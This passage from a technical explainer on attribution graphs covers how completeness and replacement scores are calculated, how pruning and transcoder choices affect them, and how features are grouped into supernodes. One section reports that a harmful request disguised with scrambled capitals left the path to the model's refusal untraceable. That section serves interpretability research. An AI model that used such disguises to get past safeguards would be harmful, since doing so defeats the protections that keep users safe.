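The two paths from the token add up to 0.478, which is the replacement score. The paths from error nodes make up the other 0.522.

To calculate completeness, we need the influence of each node that has inputs and the share of its input that comes from non-error nodes. F2 has an influence of 0.7, and F1 has an influence of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

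| Node | Influence | Non-error share of input | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| F2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.378 |
| Total | 2.12 | | 1.598 |

The completeness score is 1.598 / 2.12, or about 0.75, so a graph that is "48% explained" by the other score is "75% complete" by this one.

Completeness counts the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error. F1 gets 90% of its input from the token, and that 90% counts however much error enters at later nodes. The replacement score counts only paths that don't start at an error node, so error entering at any step lowers it. Suppose every node in a chain gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from error. Completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, while the replacement score is 0.9 for one step, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten.

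An exact formula links the two scores. Let $N$ be the average number of steps in the backward walk, which is 2.12 in the toy graph. A walk can step onto an error node only once, because it ends there, and it does so with probability $1 - \text{replacement}$. Completeness is the fraction of steps that don't lead to an error node, so

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{replacement}}{N}$$

With the toy numbers, this gives 1 − 0.522 / 2.12, or 0.75 again. Completeness is never lower than the replacement score, and the gap between them tends to grow as paths get longer.

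For a prompt about telephone interviews, Ameisen and colleagues report almost the same completeness for the CLT graph (0.80) and the PLT graph (0.78), but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Longer walks in the PLT graph help explain its lower replacement score. By the formula, its average walk takes about 2.9 steps, compared with about 1.9 in the CLT graph, and some influence is lost to error at each extra step.

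### Two ways to average completeness

The calculation above leaves out the token and error nodes, which have no inputs. A program could easily include them by accident. If it computes each node's non-error share as one minus the share from error nodes, it gives a node without inputs a share of 1 and counts it as fully explained.

In the toy graph, the token and the error nodes have a combined influence of 0.478 + 0.522 = 1. Including them changes completeness to

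$$\frac{1.598 + 1}{2.12 + 1} = \frac{2.598}{3.12} \approx 0.83$$

Nothing about the graph has improved. This average is also hard to justify, since it gives full marks to the error nodes themselves.

Ameisen and colleagues seem to have averaged only over nodes with inputs, judging by their figures. If they had included nodes without inputs, the denominator in the formula above would be $N + 1$ instead of $N$. The CLT scores for the telephone prompt would then imply an average walk of about 0.95 steps, which is impossible because every walk takes at least one. Allowing for rounding, the average could be just above 1, but then nearly every path would have to run directly to the output.

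Different programs, including Hanna and colleagues' library, may use different averages to calculate completeness, so their scores may not be comparable. To find out which average a program uses, one can enter the toy graph and see whether it returns 0.75 or 0.83. The replacement score doesn't have this ambiguity.

### Pruning

Researchers use the same influence values to decide which parts of a graph to show. The pruning procedure that Ameisen and colleagues published has two stages:

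1. Calculate the influence of every node, sort the nodes from most to least influential, and keep them from the top until they hold 80% of the total.
2. Recalculate the shares and influence values for the remaining graph. Score each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, then keep the highest-scoring edges until they hold 98% of the total.

Ameisen and colleagues describe these thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to read. The PyPI page for a packaged copy of the open library, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists the same two defaults. Hanna and colleagues use 95% for edges in their example code, so two people can get different graphs for the same prompt with the same model and transcoder.

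Suppose that each error input in the toy graph comes from its own error node, as it would if the three targets read from different layers. The nodes, in order of influence, are F2 (0.7), the token (0.478), F1 (0.42) and the three error nodes (0.28, 0.2 and 0.042). Their influences add up to 2.12. F2, the token and F1 account for 75% of this total, and adding the next node would bring the share to 89%. Pruning at a threshold of 80% therefore keeps both features and the token but removes all three error nodes.

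The remaining graph has a chain from the token to the output, plus a direct edge, and no error nodes. If we rescaled the remaining inputs to add up to 1, both scores would be perfect. We could get perfect scores for any graph this way by deleting everything except one path without error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by counting every pruned node as error when they score a pruned graph. A reader can't see a pruned feature, so the graph doesn't explain what it contributed. In the toy graph, the scores stay at 0.478 and 0.75 because the pruned nodes were already errors. But if we lower the threshold to 60%, pruning also removes F1. All of F2's input now counts as error, the replacement score falls to 0.1, and completeness falls to 0.8 / 1.7, or 0.47.

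On real graphs, the score can fall more gradually. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. So a score is hard to interpret unless we know whether it describes the full graph or the pruned one.

Long prompts raise a similar problem because the full graph may take too much computation. Ameisen and colleagues can instead trace backwards from the output, extending the graph only from the nodes that seem most influential so far, and stop at a set number of nodes. They count unexplored nodes as error while estimating influence. The packaged library's default limit is 7,500 feature nodes, according to its PyPI page. If unexplored nodes also count as error in the final score, a low score on a long prompt may be partly due to stopping early.

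### What the scores cannot show

Removing the minus signs can make error look much less important than it is. For example, a feature that becomes active when its input exceeds 0.8 might receive +10 from one readable feature, −9.5 from another and +0.5 from an error node, for a total of 1. Without the error node, the total would be 0.5 and the feature would stay inactive. Yet with the minus signs removed, the error node's share of the input is only 0.5 / 20, or 2.5%.

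Taking absolute values can also make error look more important than it is. If a feature receives +5 and −5 from two error nodes and +2 from a readable feature, the errors cancel out but still count as 83% of the input. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. This would raise the error share in the first example only to 4.8%, and it would ignore inhibition.

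The scores also don't distinguish features that raise an answer's logit from features that lower it. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the logit for "football". If both words are output nodes, both effects count as influence. A reader has to check the signs of the original edges to tell them apart.

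A feature also counts as explained even if nobody knows what it represents. Suppose researchers can't make sense of F1 in the toy graph. They can follow only the direct edge from the token, which carries 0.1 of the influence, but the replacement score is still 0.478. Many features are only partly understandable, and a convincing label can be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled arithmetic features from text examples alone, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They noticed such mistakes only because they could check each feature on every addition problem in the range they studied. Researchers have no comparable list of cases for a feature about refusing a request, for example.

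For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues measured the interpretability of features separately, using two tests scored by a language model, and still relied heavily on their own judgement. Neither graph score includes the results of these tests. A score of 0.6 means that 60% of the influence can be traced from the prompt through features, but the share a person understands may be much smaller.

The scores also count attention as fully explained, because the graph has no error nodes for unexplained attention patterns. A model with attention layers but no MLPs would have no error nodes at all, since the transcoder would have nothing to reconstruct. Both scores would be exactly 1 for every prompt, although the graph would explain none of the attention patterns. The uninformative graphs for copied words can score well for the same reason.

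The published averages exclude some of these cases. Zhuo and colleagues, following Ameisen and colleagues' approach, kept a prompt only if the correct next token was fairly rare, had not already appeared in the prompt, and was not too easy to predict. This filter keeps simple copying from inflating the average, but it doesn't identify other answers that depend on attention, such as the choice of a letter in a multiple-choice question.

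A transcoder can also score higher just by using more features. If researchers treated every neuron as a feature, the reconstruction would be exact and both scores would be 1, but the graph would show the same neurons that transcoders were meant to replace. For their neuron baseline, Ameisen and colleagues therefore set the activation cutoff so that the remaining neurons were roughly as interpretable as the features in their smallest transcoder.

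Zhuo and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they compared four ways of training a CLT. The JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction error, with an FVU of 32% compared with 27% to 29% for the others, but the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer in the other versions, which give influence more routes through the graph. The explanation is plausible, but they couldn't test it directly because training stalled before the JumpReLU version got down to the target of 360. Their own method had the highest score with 360 active features, so its lead over JumpReLU can't be due to having more features.

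## What share published graphs account for

Two of the best-documented replacement scores are almost identical. Ameisen and colleagues report 0.61 for one prompt on their 18-layer research model, and Zhuo and colleagues report an average of 0.617 over 100 prompts on Qwen3-8B-Base. In both cases, about 60% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt through features, and the other 40% comes from error nodes. Other published scores range from 0.37 to about 0.8. The score depends on the transcoder, the model and the prompts, so it is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

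### Anthropic's two models

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes, starting at 300,000 features. Their largest CLT for the research model has a much lower reconstruction error than their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Active features per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |
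| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's CLT fails to reconstruct almost twice as large a share of the MLP outputs as the research model's CLT does, even though it has three times as many features and more than twice as many active on each token. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku's features often represent richer abstractions than the research model's, so Haiku may need a larger dictionary.

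Adding features reduced the error on both models. On the research model, the number of active features stayed about the same. On Haiku, larger dictionaries tended to activate more features, so the researchers raised the sparsity penalty as the dictionaries grew, and the number of active features fell too.

The 50% match between the replacement model and the original comes from the research model and covers only tokens that the research model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The match on all tokens could be higher or lower, because including easier tokens would raise it and including tokens the model gets wrong would probably lower it.

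The estimate that graphs give insight for about a quarter of prompts comes from work on Haiku. The graph scores below come from the research model, so they don't measure how much of a typical Haiku graph was error.

### One prompt and an average over 260

On the telephone prompt, the replacement score is 0.61 for the CLT graph and 0.37 for the PLT graph, so error nodes are the source of 39% of the influence in the first and 63% in the second. Both dictionaries have 10 million features, but the CLT has far more parameters because each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others.

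One prompt can't establish a typical score, but Ameisen and colleagues also averaged both scores over 260 short passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, excluding its books. They published the averages as a chart and wrote that moving from PLTs to CLTs brought the biggest improvement, while adding features brought large but diminishing returns.

These passages are ordinary text, unlike the Dallas prompt. One ends in "Good", and the next word is "luck". Another, which reads like a patent, ends in "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled". The averages therefore describe graphs for text like this, while researchers usually study questions they have chosen or written themselves.

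### Scores after pruning

The graph that a person reads is smaller and explains less. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for another made-up acronym prompt at four thresholds:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first pruning step, from 236 nodes to 137, lowers completeness by only 0.04. The last step, from 55 to 27, lowers it by 0.12, which is about ten times as much per node removed. At the default threshold, 30% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by their influence, comes from error nodes or pruned nodes.

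Ameisen and colleagues don't specify whether the telephone scores describe the full graphs or the pruned ones. The scores appear next to links to pruned graphs, but just after a discussion of unpruned averages. If they describe the full graphs, the pruned ones explain less than 0.61 suggests.

Researchers can also get a small graph by training a sparser transcoder. In the joint review *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues compared this approach with pruning on GPT-2 and found that combining them works best. They recommend training a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as you want to end up with, then pruning the rest.

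Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their final supernode diagrams. But because omitted nodes count as error, a diagram drawn from a pruned graph can't have a higher replacement score than the pruned graph itself.

### Four transcoders for one open model

Zhuo and colleagues give much more detailed results for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 8 billion parameters and 36 layers. They trained four CLTs on it, each with 32,768 features per layer, or about 1.2 million in total. The CLTs differ in how they select the features that are active on a token:

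- **Per-Layer TopK** keeps the 10 strongest features in each layer, for a total of 360.
- **Cross-Layer TopK**, the researchers' own method, ranks the features of all 36 layers together and keeps the 360 strongest. A feature's strength is its activation multiplied by the combined length of its decoder vectors.
- **Cross-Layer BatchTopK** shares one budget across all layers and all tokens in a training batch. Since there is no such batch when someone later uses the CLT, the researchers then estimate a fixed activation threshold for each feature.
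- **JumpReLU**, which Ameisen and colleagues used, learns a threshold for each feature during training. Zhuo and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the number of active features towards 360, but training stalled at 452.

They drew graphs for the same 100 prompts with each CLT. To exclude easy tokens, they left out those the model predicted with more than about 82% confidence, close to the 80% limit that Ameisen and colleagues used for the match rate.

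| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

Cross-Layer TopK has the lowest error and the highest scores. Its advantage over Per-Layer TopK comes from moving active features to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. It uses an average of 14.4 features in layer 16 and 0.9 in the last layer. This allocation lowers the error by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in layers 15 to 19, where Per-Layer TopK has an FVU of more than 40%, but raises the error in the last nine layers.

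Even after this improvement, the middle layers remain poorly reconstructed. If Qwen's more abstract features are in the middle layers, as they are in Anthropic's models, the error is largest where we would expect many of the intermediate steps a graph is supposed to reveal.

A transcoder's error should be measured with the transcoder set up as people will use it. BatchTopK had the lowest fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) during training, at 26.98%, but its FVU rose to 29.04% when fixed thresholds replaced selection by batch. The estimated thresholds were too high, so fewer features were active.

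Zhuo and colleagues' table gives average scores but not how much they vary between prompts. If the difference between two methods had a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, the average difference over 100 prompts would have a standard error of 0.01. Cross-Layer TopK's lead of 0.04 over Per-Layer TopK would then be too large to attribute to chance, but JumpReLU's lead of 0.012 over Per-Layer TopK could be due to chance.

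### Why the worst reconstruction came second

Zhuo and colleagues attribute JumpReLU's second place on replacement score to its larger number of active features. Because of how the score is calculated, extra features could raise it without improving the reconstruction.

Suppose a node receives +3 from one readable feature and +1 from error, so error supplies a quarter of its input. Another transcoder might represent the same +3 with four features that contribute +3, +2, −1 and −1. Because the calculation ignores minus signs, these features count as 7, and the error's share falls from 1/4 to 1/8 even though the error is still +1.

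Zhuo and colleagues don't test whether this happened in their graphs, but the possibility is a good reason to compare replacement scores only between transcoders with similar numbers of active features. The cleanest comparison in the table is therefore between the two methods with exactly 360 active features.

JumpReLU may also have reconstructed poorly because it is hard to train. By the end of training, 41.2% of its features had stopped activating, compared with about 3% for the TopK methods, leaving roughly 690,000 working features out of 1.2 million. Lindsey and colleagues got their best CLT results on GPT-2 with JumpReLU and a different sparsity penalty, although they found that JumpReLU needed more tuning than TopK. So the Qwen result doesn't show which method is better in general.

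### How many features a lower error would take

Zhuo and colleagues also trained Cross-Layer TopK with different dictionary sizes, from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, always with an average of 10 active features per layer. Keeping this number fixed isolates the effect of dictionary size, which Ameisen and colleagues' Haiku runs couldn't do because the number of active features changed as well. The FVU fell as a power of the number of features per layer, $m$:

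$$\mathrm{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}$$

Doubling the dictionary multiplies the FVU by $2^{-0.16}$, or about 0.895, which is a reduction of about 11%. To lower the FVU from 27.07% to 10%, the dictionary would have to grow by a factor $r$ such that

$$r^{-0.16} = \frac{10}{27.07}, \qquad r = 2.707^{1/0.16} \approx 500$$

That would mean about 600 million features in total, 20 times as many as in Haiku's CLT. This is only a rough indication of the difficulty, because the largest dictionary in the experiment was four times the size of the smallest, and the fit may not hold for one 500 times larger still. The result also depends on how the exponent was rounded, since 0.155 gives a factor of about 620 and 0.165 gives about 420.

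Adding active features also lowers the error, but more slowly. When Zhuo and colleagues varied the average number per layer from 5 to 20, each doubling cut the FVU by about 9%. Reaching an FVU of 10% this way alone would take more than 700,000 active features per token, well over half the dictionary, which would make the graph useless to a human reader.

Ameisen and colleagues reached an error of about 11.5% on their research model, so an error near 10% is achievable for at least some models. For larger models, the compute required is a serious obstacle. Each feature in a 36-layer CLT has 18.5 decoder vectors on average, and Zhuo and colleagues say compute requirements kept them from training larger dictionaries.

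A lower reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee a better graph. Lindsey and colleagues added skip connections to PLTs on GPT-2, giving each transcoder a linear path from input to output that bypasses the sparse features. The skip connections lowered the reconstruction error but didn't improve the replacement score, possibly because they pass on errors from earlier layers. Lindsey and colleagues also fine-tuned the transcoders to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original model's, but that didn't improve the replacement score either.

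Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), who present an open library for training CLTs in *CLT-Forge*, tried training directly for the replacement score and got unstable, noisy results. Researchers therefore still train transcoders to reduce reconstruction error, even though this error doesn't reliably predict how complete the graphs will be.

### GPT-2, Llama and long conversations

Draye and colleagues report much higher graph scores than Zhuo and colleagues. On GPT-2 and the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, they report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. Their CLTs leave 20% to 30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained (the FVU). Zhuo and colleagues' best CLT had an FVU within that range, 27%, but a replacement score of only 0.617.

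The number of layers may account for part of the gap, because errors can enter a path through 16 layers at fewer points than a path through 36. The prompts may also have been easier. Draye and colleagues show one GPT-2 graph, with a replacement score of 0.77, for the short, familiar prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', which has an obvious answer. They give the same approximate figures for both models and don't say which prompts they used, so we can't tell how much each factor matters.

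Lindsey and colleagues describe their GPT-2 set-up more clearly. They trained each transcoder on 100 million tokens, kept the number of parameters roughly equal, and scored unpruned graphs on 260 curated prompts. They plot replacement scores against the number of active features, so readers can compare equally sparse transcoders. CLTs also lead under these conditions, which suggests that extra parameters alone don't explain their lead on the telephone prompt.

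Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, address conversations that are too long for ordinary graphs. They average the model's activity over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the averages. They estimate that this reduces the number of candidate nodes for a 10-turn conversation of 250 tokens from 128,000 to about 5,000. But the graph for one 14-turn conversation still had about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges after pruning at the default thresholds.

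The evaluation covered graphs for 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 100 each with two, four and six turns. It compared the turn-averaged SAE with an ordinary per-token SAE and with a nested SAE, in which half of the features learn to reconstruct the average of a turn while the full set reconstructs individual tokens. The nested SAE had the highest replacement and completeness scores at every length, and the turn-averaged SAE had the lowest. The nested SAE's error on individual tokens was slightly higher than the ordinary SAE's (16.7% compared with 16.2%), so here too the SAE with the lower reconstruction error didn't produce the more complete graph.

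Both scores rose as conversations got longer, but this doesn't necessarily mean that graphs explain long conversations better. Der and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that token embeddings may account for a smaller share of the influence. They haven't tested either explanation.

Their scores also measure something different from those of transcoder graphs. The SAEs cover only four of the model's layers, and a single edge represents everything the model does between two of these layers. A path back to the prompt therefore has few places where it could end in an error node. A high score would mean that the SAEs capture the model's activity well at those four layers, but the computation between them could still be unexplained.

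### Which figures can be compared

Comparisons within one study are the safest. Zhuo and colleagues' four CLTs use the same model, dictionary size and prompts, so we can compare their replacement scores if we allow for their different numbers of active features. The two telephone graphs use the same model and the same number of features, but they cover only one prompt.

Completeness scores are especially misleading when comparing models. The telephone CLT graph and the average Qwen graph have nearly the same replacement score, but their completeness scores are 0.80 and 0.902, which suggests that the Qwen graphs leave half as much unexplained. The Qwen graphs do lose less at each step, but by the formula linking the two scores, their paths average roughly 3.9 steps instead of 1.9, so the total loss is about the same.

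Reconstruction errors are hard to compare because researchers divide by different quantities. Where the FVU uses the variance, Der and colleagues use the average squared size of the vectors, which is the variance plus the squared length of the average vector:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y \rVert^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2\right] + \lVert \bar{y} \rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is never smaller than the variance, so this method never gives a higher error than the FVU. If the two terms on the right are equal, an FVU of 20% becomes an error of 10%. Ameisen and colleagues call their figures of 11.5% and 21.7% "normalized", which could refer to either method. We therefore can't safely conclude from 21.7% and 27% that Haiku's CLT is better than Qwen's. Der and colleagues' figures are even less comparable, because their SAEs reconstruct the residual stream rather than MLP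 outputs.

Researchers could make the scores easier to interpret by adding a baseline. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a recent finding that SAEs whose feature directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The survey doesn't report the same result for graph scores, but researchers could check by drawing graphs with a nearly random transcoder on the same prompts. A trained transcoder's score of 0.6 would be much less impressive if the nearly random one scored 0.5 than if it scored 0.1.

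## Why graphs break up or become ambiguous

An attribution graph can fail to explain an answer in two ways. The path from the answer back to the prompt may end at an error node, so a reader sees the last steps of the computation but not what led to them. Or the path may reach the prompt through so many overlapping features that a reader could interpret it in several equally reasonable ways. The completeness and replacement scores only measure how much influence comes from error nodes, so a graph can score highly and still be ambiguous.

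### Broken paths

A path breaks where the dictionary has no feature for a step, because tracing stops at the error node that stands in for the missing feature.

Long chains of amplifying features, such as the seven Copenhagen features in the PLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", break especially easily. If the dictionary lacked the fourth feature, an error node would supply its contribution to the fifth. The first three could still reach the fifth directly through the residual stream, but the reader couldn't trace the missing feature's boost. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking".

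A longer chain is more likely to have a missing feature. If each feature independently had a 95% chance of being in the dictionary, a chain of seven would be complete only about 70% of the time. A CLT reduces this risk by collapsing the chain, so fewer features have to be present.

### How losses compound

Even if no single step breaks the path, a little influence can leak to error nodes at every step, as in the earlier example of a chain that loses 10% each time. Let $c$ be the share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features, and let $k$ be the number of steps from the output back to the prompt. If $c$ is the same at every step, the share of influence that a reader can trace all the way back is

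$$r = c^{\,k}$$

Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths for a prompt that asks for an analogy about capitals: 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. We can combine these with the completeness scores for the telephone prompt and compare the result with that prompt's replacement scores:

| Graph | Completeness, $c$ | Path length, $k$ | $c^{\,k}$ | Reported replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
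| CLT | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| PLT | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The match is close, but it may be partly luck, because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts. The formula also ignores differences between nodes and between paths. However, the exact formula linking the two scores, applied to the telephone scores, also implies longer paths in the PLT graph.

If losses compound in this way, path length explains most of the difference between the two transcoders, because the CLT graph loses only slightly less influence at each step. If the PLT graph kept its completeness of 0.78 but had paths of only 2.3 steps, it would retain about 0.56 of the influence, nearly as much as the CLT graph.

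Compounding also makes long chains of reasoning hard to trace. Features and tokens would have to supply about 98% of the input at each of five steps to keep 90% of the influence.

The replacement score doesn't show where influence is lost. Suppose two graphs both score 0.5. In the first, a reader can trace half of the influence without loss, but the other half comes from an error node connected directly to the output. In the second, every path gradually loses half of its influence. A reader of the first graph may miss an entire mechanism, while a reader of the second can probably see the outline of each mechanism. Telling these cases apart requires looking at where the error nodes are.

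### A request in scrambled capitals

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user disguised a harmful request by scrambling its capital letters, and the model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal where the reply began, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. This broke the path from the request to the refusal almost completely, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

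They don't find this surprising, because the request looks very different from typical prompts and the transcoder probably reconstructs the model's activity on it poorly. The model must still have extracted something from the disguised words that led it to refuse, but the transcoder didn't represent it in features a person could follow.

Average scores reveal little about such failures because researchers calculate them on more ordinary text. A transcoder could score well on the Pile passages and still be useless for a disguised request. This seriously limits the use of graphs to study attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because these attempts often rely on strange wording.

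### Features that are too specific

Larger dictionaries lower reconstruction error and should leave fewer gaps, but they can make features harder to interpret as a group. One reason is feature splitting, in which a dictionary represents a single concept with many narrower features. For example, it might learn separate features for saying "during" in different contexts instead of one "say 'during'" feature.

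Ameisen and colleagues tested for this with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Each "say 'during'" feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and these features seemed to become less general as the CLT got larger.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. A dictionary might have a feature for New York, another for Los Angeles, and a third for all other US cities. Someone who compared a graph about New York with one about Boston would find different features at the same step. They might conclude that the model handles the two cities differently, even if the difference is only in the dictionary.

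Feature splitting and absorption make it hard to tell whether a mechanism generalises. Two graphs may share no features at a step because the model did something different, or because the dictionary splits the same concept into two features.

A smaller dictionary may have more general features, but it captures less of the computation, so more paths end in error nodes. Enlarging the dictionary captures some of the missing computation but may divide each step among more features. Ameisen and colleagues think resolving this trade-off will probably require hierarchical dictionaries, which could contain both a general "say 'during'" feature and its more specific versions.

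### Many weak contributors

Graphs often contain many features with similar roles, each contributing only part of a step. In the acronym graph for "National Digital Analytics Group", six features promote a D as the first remaining letter, but only one promotes an A in the next position. Ameisen and colleagues found that reversing the A feature's activation had only a minor effect on the output. They had to push it five times as far in the negative direction to see a clear effect. They attribute this partly to there being only one such feature and partly to its indirect route to the output.

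A step divided among many features can also disappear when researchers prune the graph. If one feature with an influence of 0.1 carries the step, it would probably survive pruning. If twenty features share the step, each with an influence of 0.005, their combined influence is just as large, but pruning ranks nodes individually and could remove all twenty. The graph would then have a gap even though the dictionary had captured the step.

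Some features are also ambiguous on their own because they respond to several unrelated things, such as the feature for "synergy" and Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues note that features are often polysemantic when only weakly active. A researcher has to decide which meaning matters on the prompt, usually by looking at the surrounding features. This is reasonable but makes the interpretation partly circular. If a researcher labels a feature "Michael Jordan" because it feeds a basketball feature, that connection isn't independent evidence that the model went from Jordan to basketball.

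Text examples can also mislead because they draw attention to the word on which a feature is active and the words nearby. *ADAG* reports a test of how much nearby words contribute to the activation of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers took 128 random neurons from each layer, found the passages that activated them most, and measured how much each earlier token contributed. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, someone reading only the nearby words may miss much of what activated the neuron. The test didn't cover transcoder features, but researchers label those from the same kind of examples.

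### How grouping changes the story

Researchers deal with splitting and weak contributors by combining features into supernodes. Depending on what they want to show, they may group features that respond to similar text, promote similar outputs, or have similar connections. Ameisen and colleagues generally want a supernode's features to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They call the grouping "inherently somewhat subjective" and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

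The choice can change what a diagram seems to show. Suppose that three sets of features contribute to "say Austin" in a graph of the Dallas prompt:

| Features | Contribution to "say Austin" |
|---|---|
| Texas as a state | 1.2 |
| Cities in Texas | 0.9 |
| Dallas | 0.4 |

If a researcher groups the features for Texan cities with Texas, the Texas supernode contributes 2.1 and Dallas 0.4. The diagram then suggests that the model mainly finds the state and then its capital. If the researcher groups them with Dallas instead, Texas contributes 1.2 and Dallas 1.3, so the shortcut from Dallas to Austin looks slightly stronger. Both groupings are defensible, and the underlying graph has the same edges either way.

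An algorithm can make the grouping repeatable, but someone still has to decide what a good group is. *ADAG* notes that this was unclear because people had always grouped features by hand. It proposes three criteria: members of a group should have similar roles, they shouldn't have opposite effects on the output, and a few groups shouldn't contain most of the features.

The algorithm for grouping neurons counts two as similar only if they match in both which prompt tokens activate them and which outputs they promote. On questions about state capitals, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with 10% to 14% of pairs under k-means, a standard clustering method.

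The groups still overlapped heavily. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 if the groups are clearly separate and close to 0 if a typical member is about as similar to a neighbouring group as to its own. Their algorithm scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, and none of the nine methods they compared scored above 0.27. They also chose the number of groups by hand. If the neurons don't fall into clearly separate groups, any division into distinct groups will be partly arbitrary.

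### Letting a language model choose the groups

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the whole task to GPT-5 mini. The model described each feature using five text examples and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. It then grouped the 50 most influential features, added the others in batches, and revised the groups at the end. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and about 60 cents for one with 585 features.

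They compared the results with human groupings of 15 graphs from Gemma-2-2B. A language model received a description of each group with ten pieces of text and had to identify the five that activated a feature in the group. In a second test, it had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group from a list of ten.

| Grouping | Average features per group | Text test | Feature test |
|---|---|---|---|
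| Human | 4.9 | 81.8% | 66.6% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 4.0 | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Automatic, all features | 26.4 | 83.2% | 93.4% |
| Random | not reported | 54.7% | 22.1% |

Both tests clearly separate sensible groups from random ones. But on the text test, automatic groups with an average of 26 features scored about the same as human-made groups with five. We can therefore use the text test to reject a nonsensical grouping, but not to choose the better of two sensible ones.

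The automatic groups score higher on the feature test, but the comparison may not be fair. The wrong options come from features that the grouping left out. When the language model has sorted the whole graph, the features left out are mostly ones it classified as irrelevant, so they are probably easier to rule out.

Patel and colleagues also tried 100 two-step questions, such as finding the capital of the state that contains a city. Their method produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained features for the intermediate step, but the method missed them. In the last one, the pruned graph contained no such features, so no grouping method could have found the step.

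The method groups features using only their descriptions and the prompt with its likely next tokens. It ignores the layer and token where each feature is active, as well as the edges between features. It could therefore group two features because both are about Texas, even if one helps identify the state and the other helps produce the answer. On arithmetic problems, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure of the computation. The method makes a graph faster to read, but a person still has to work out how the groups interact.

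### Testing features with probe prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), a revision of the 2025 probe-prompting paper, groups features by how they behave on several related prompts. For each original prompt, a language model writes four or five "probes", which are prompts with similar grammar but different content. The researchers then record which word activates each feature most on each probe.

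For example, the probes help to interpret a feature from the Dallas graph that is weakly active on the word "is" in the original prompt. It might detect the word "is", respond to something specific to the Dallas question, or promote the next word. On the probes, it is most active on words such as "is", "the" and "as", and its strongest activation comes immediately before "capital". The feature therefore seems to promote the word "capital", and the method labels it "Say (capital)".

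Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, detecting a family of related words, representing a relationship, or promoting an output. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone who disagrees with a grouping can check which rule produced it, which isn't possible when a person groups features by intuition.

Birardi and Paulo compared their Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B with a human version on Neuronpedia:

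| | Human grouping | Probe prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Features grouped | 21 | 458 |
| Supernodes | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness score | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement score | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Successful swaps to Austin | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

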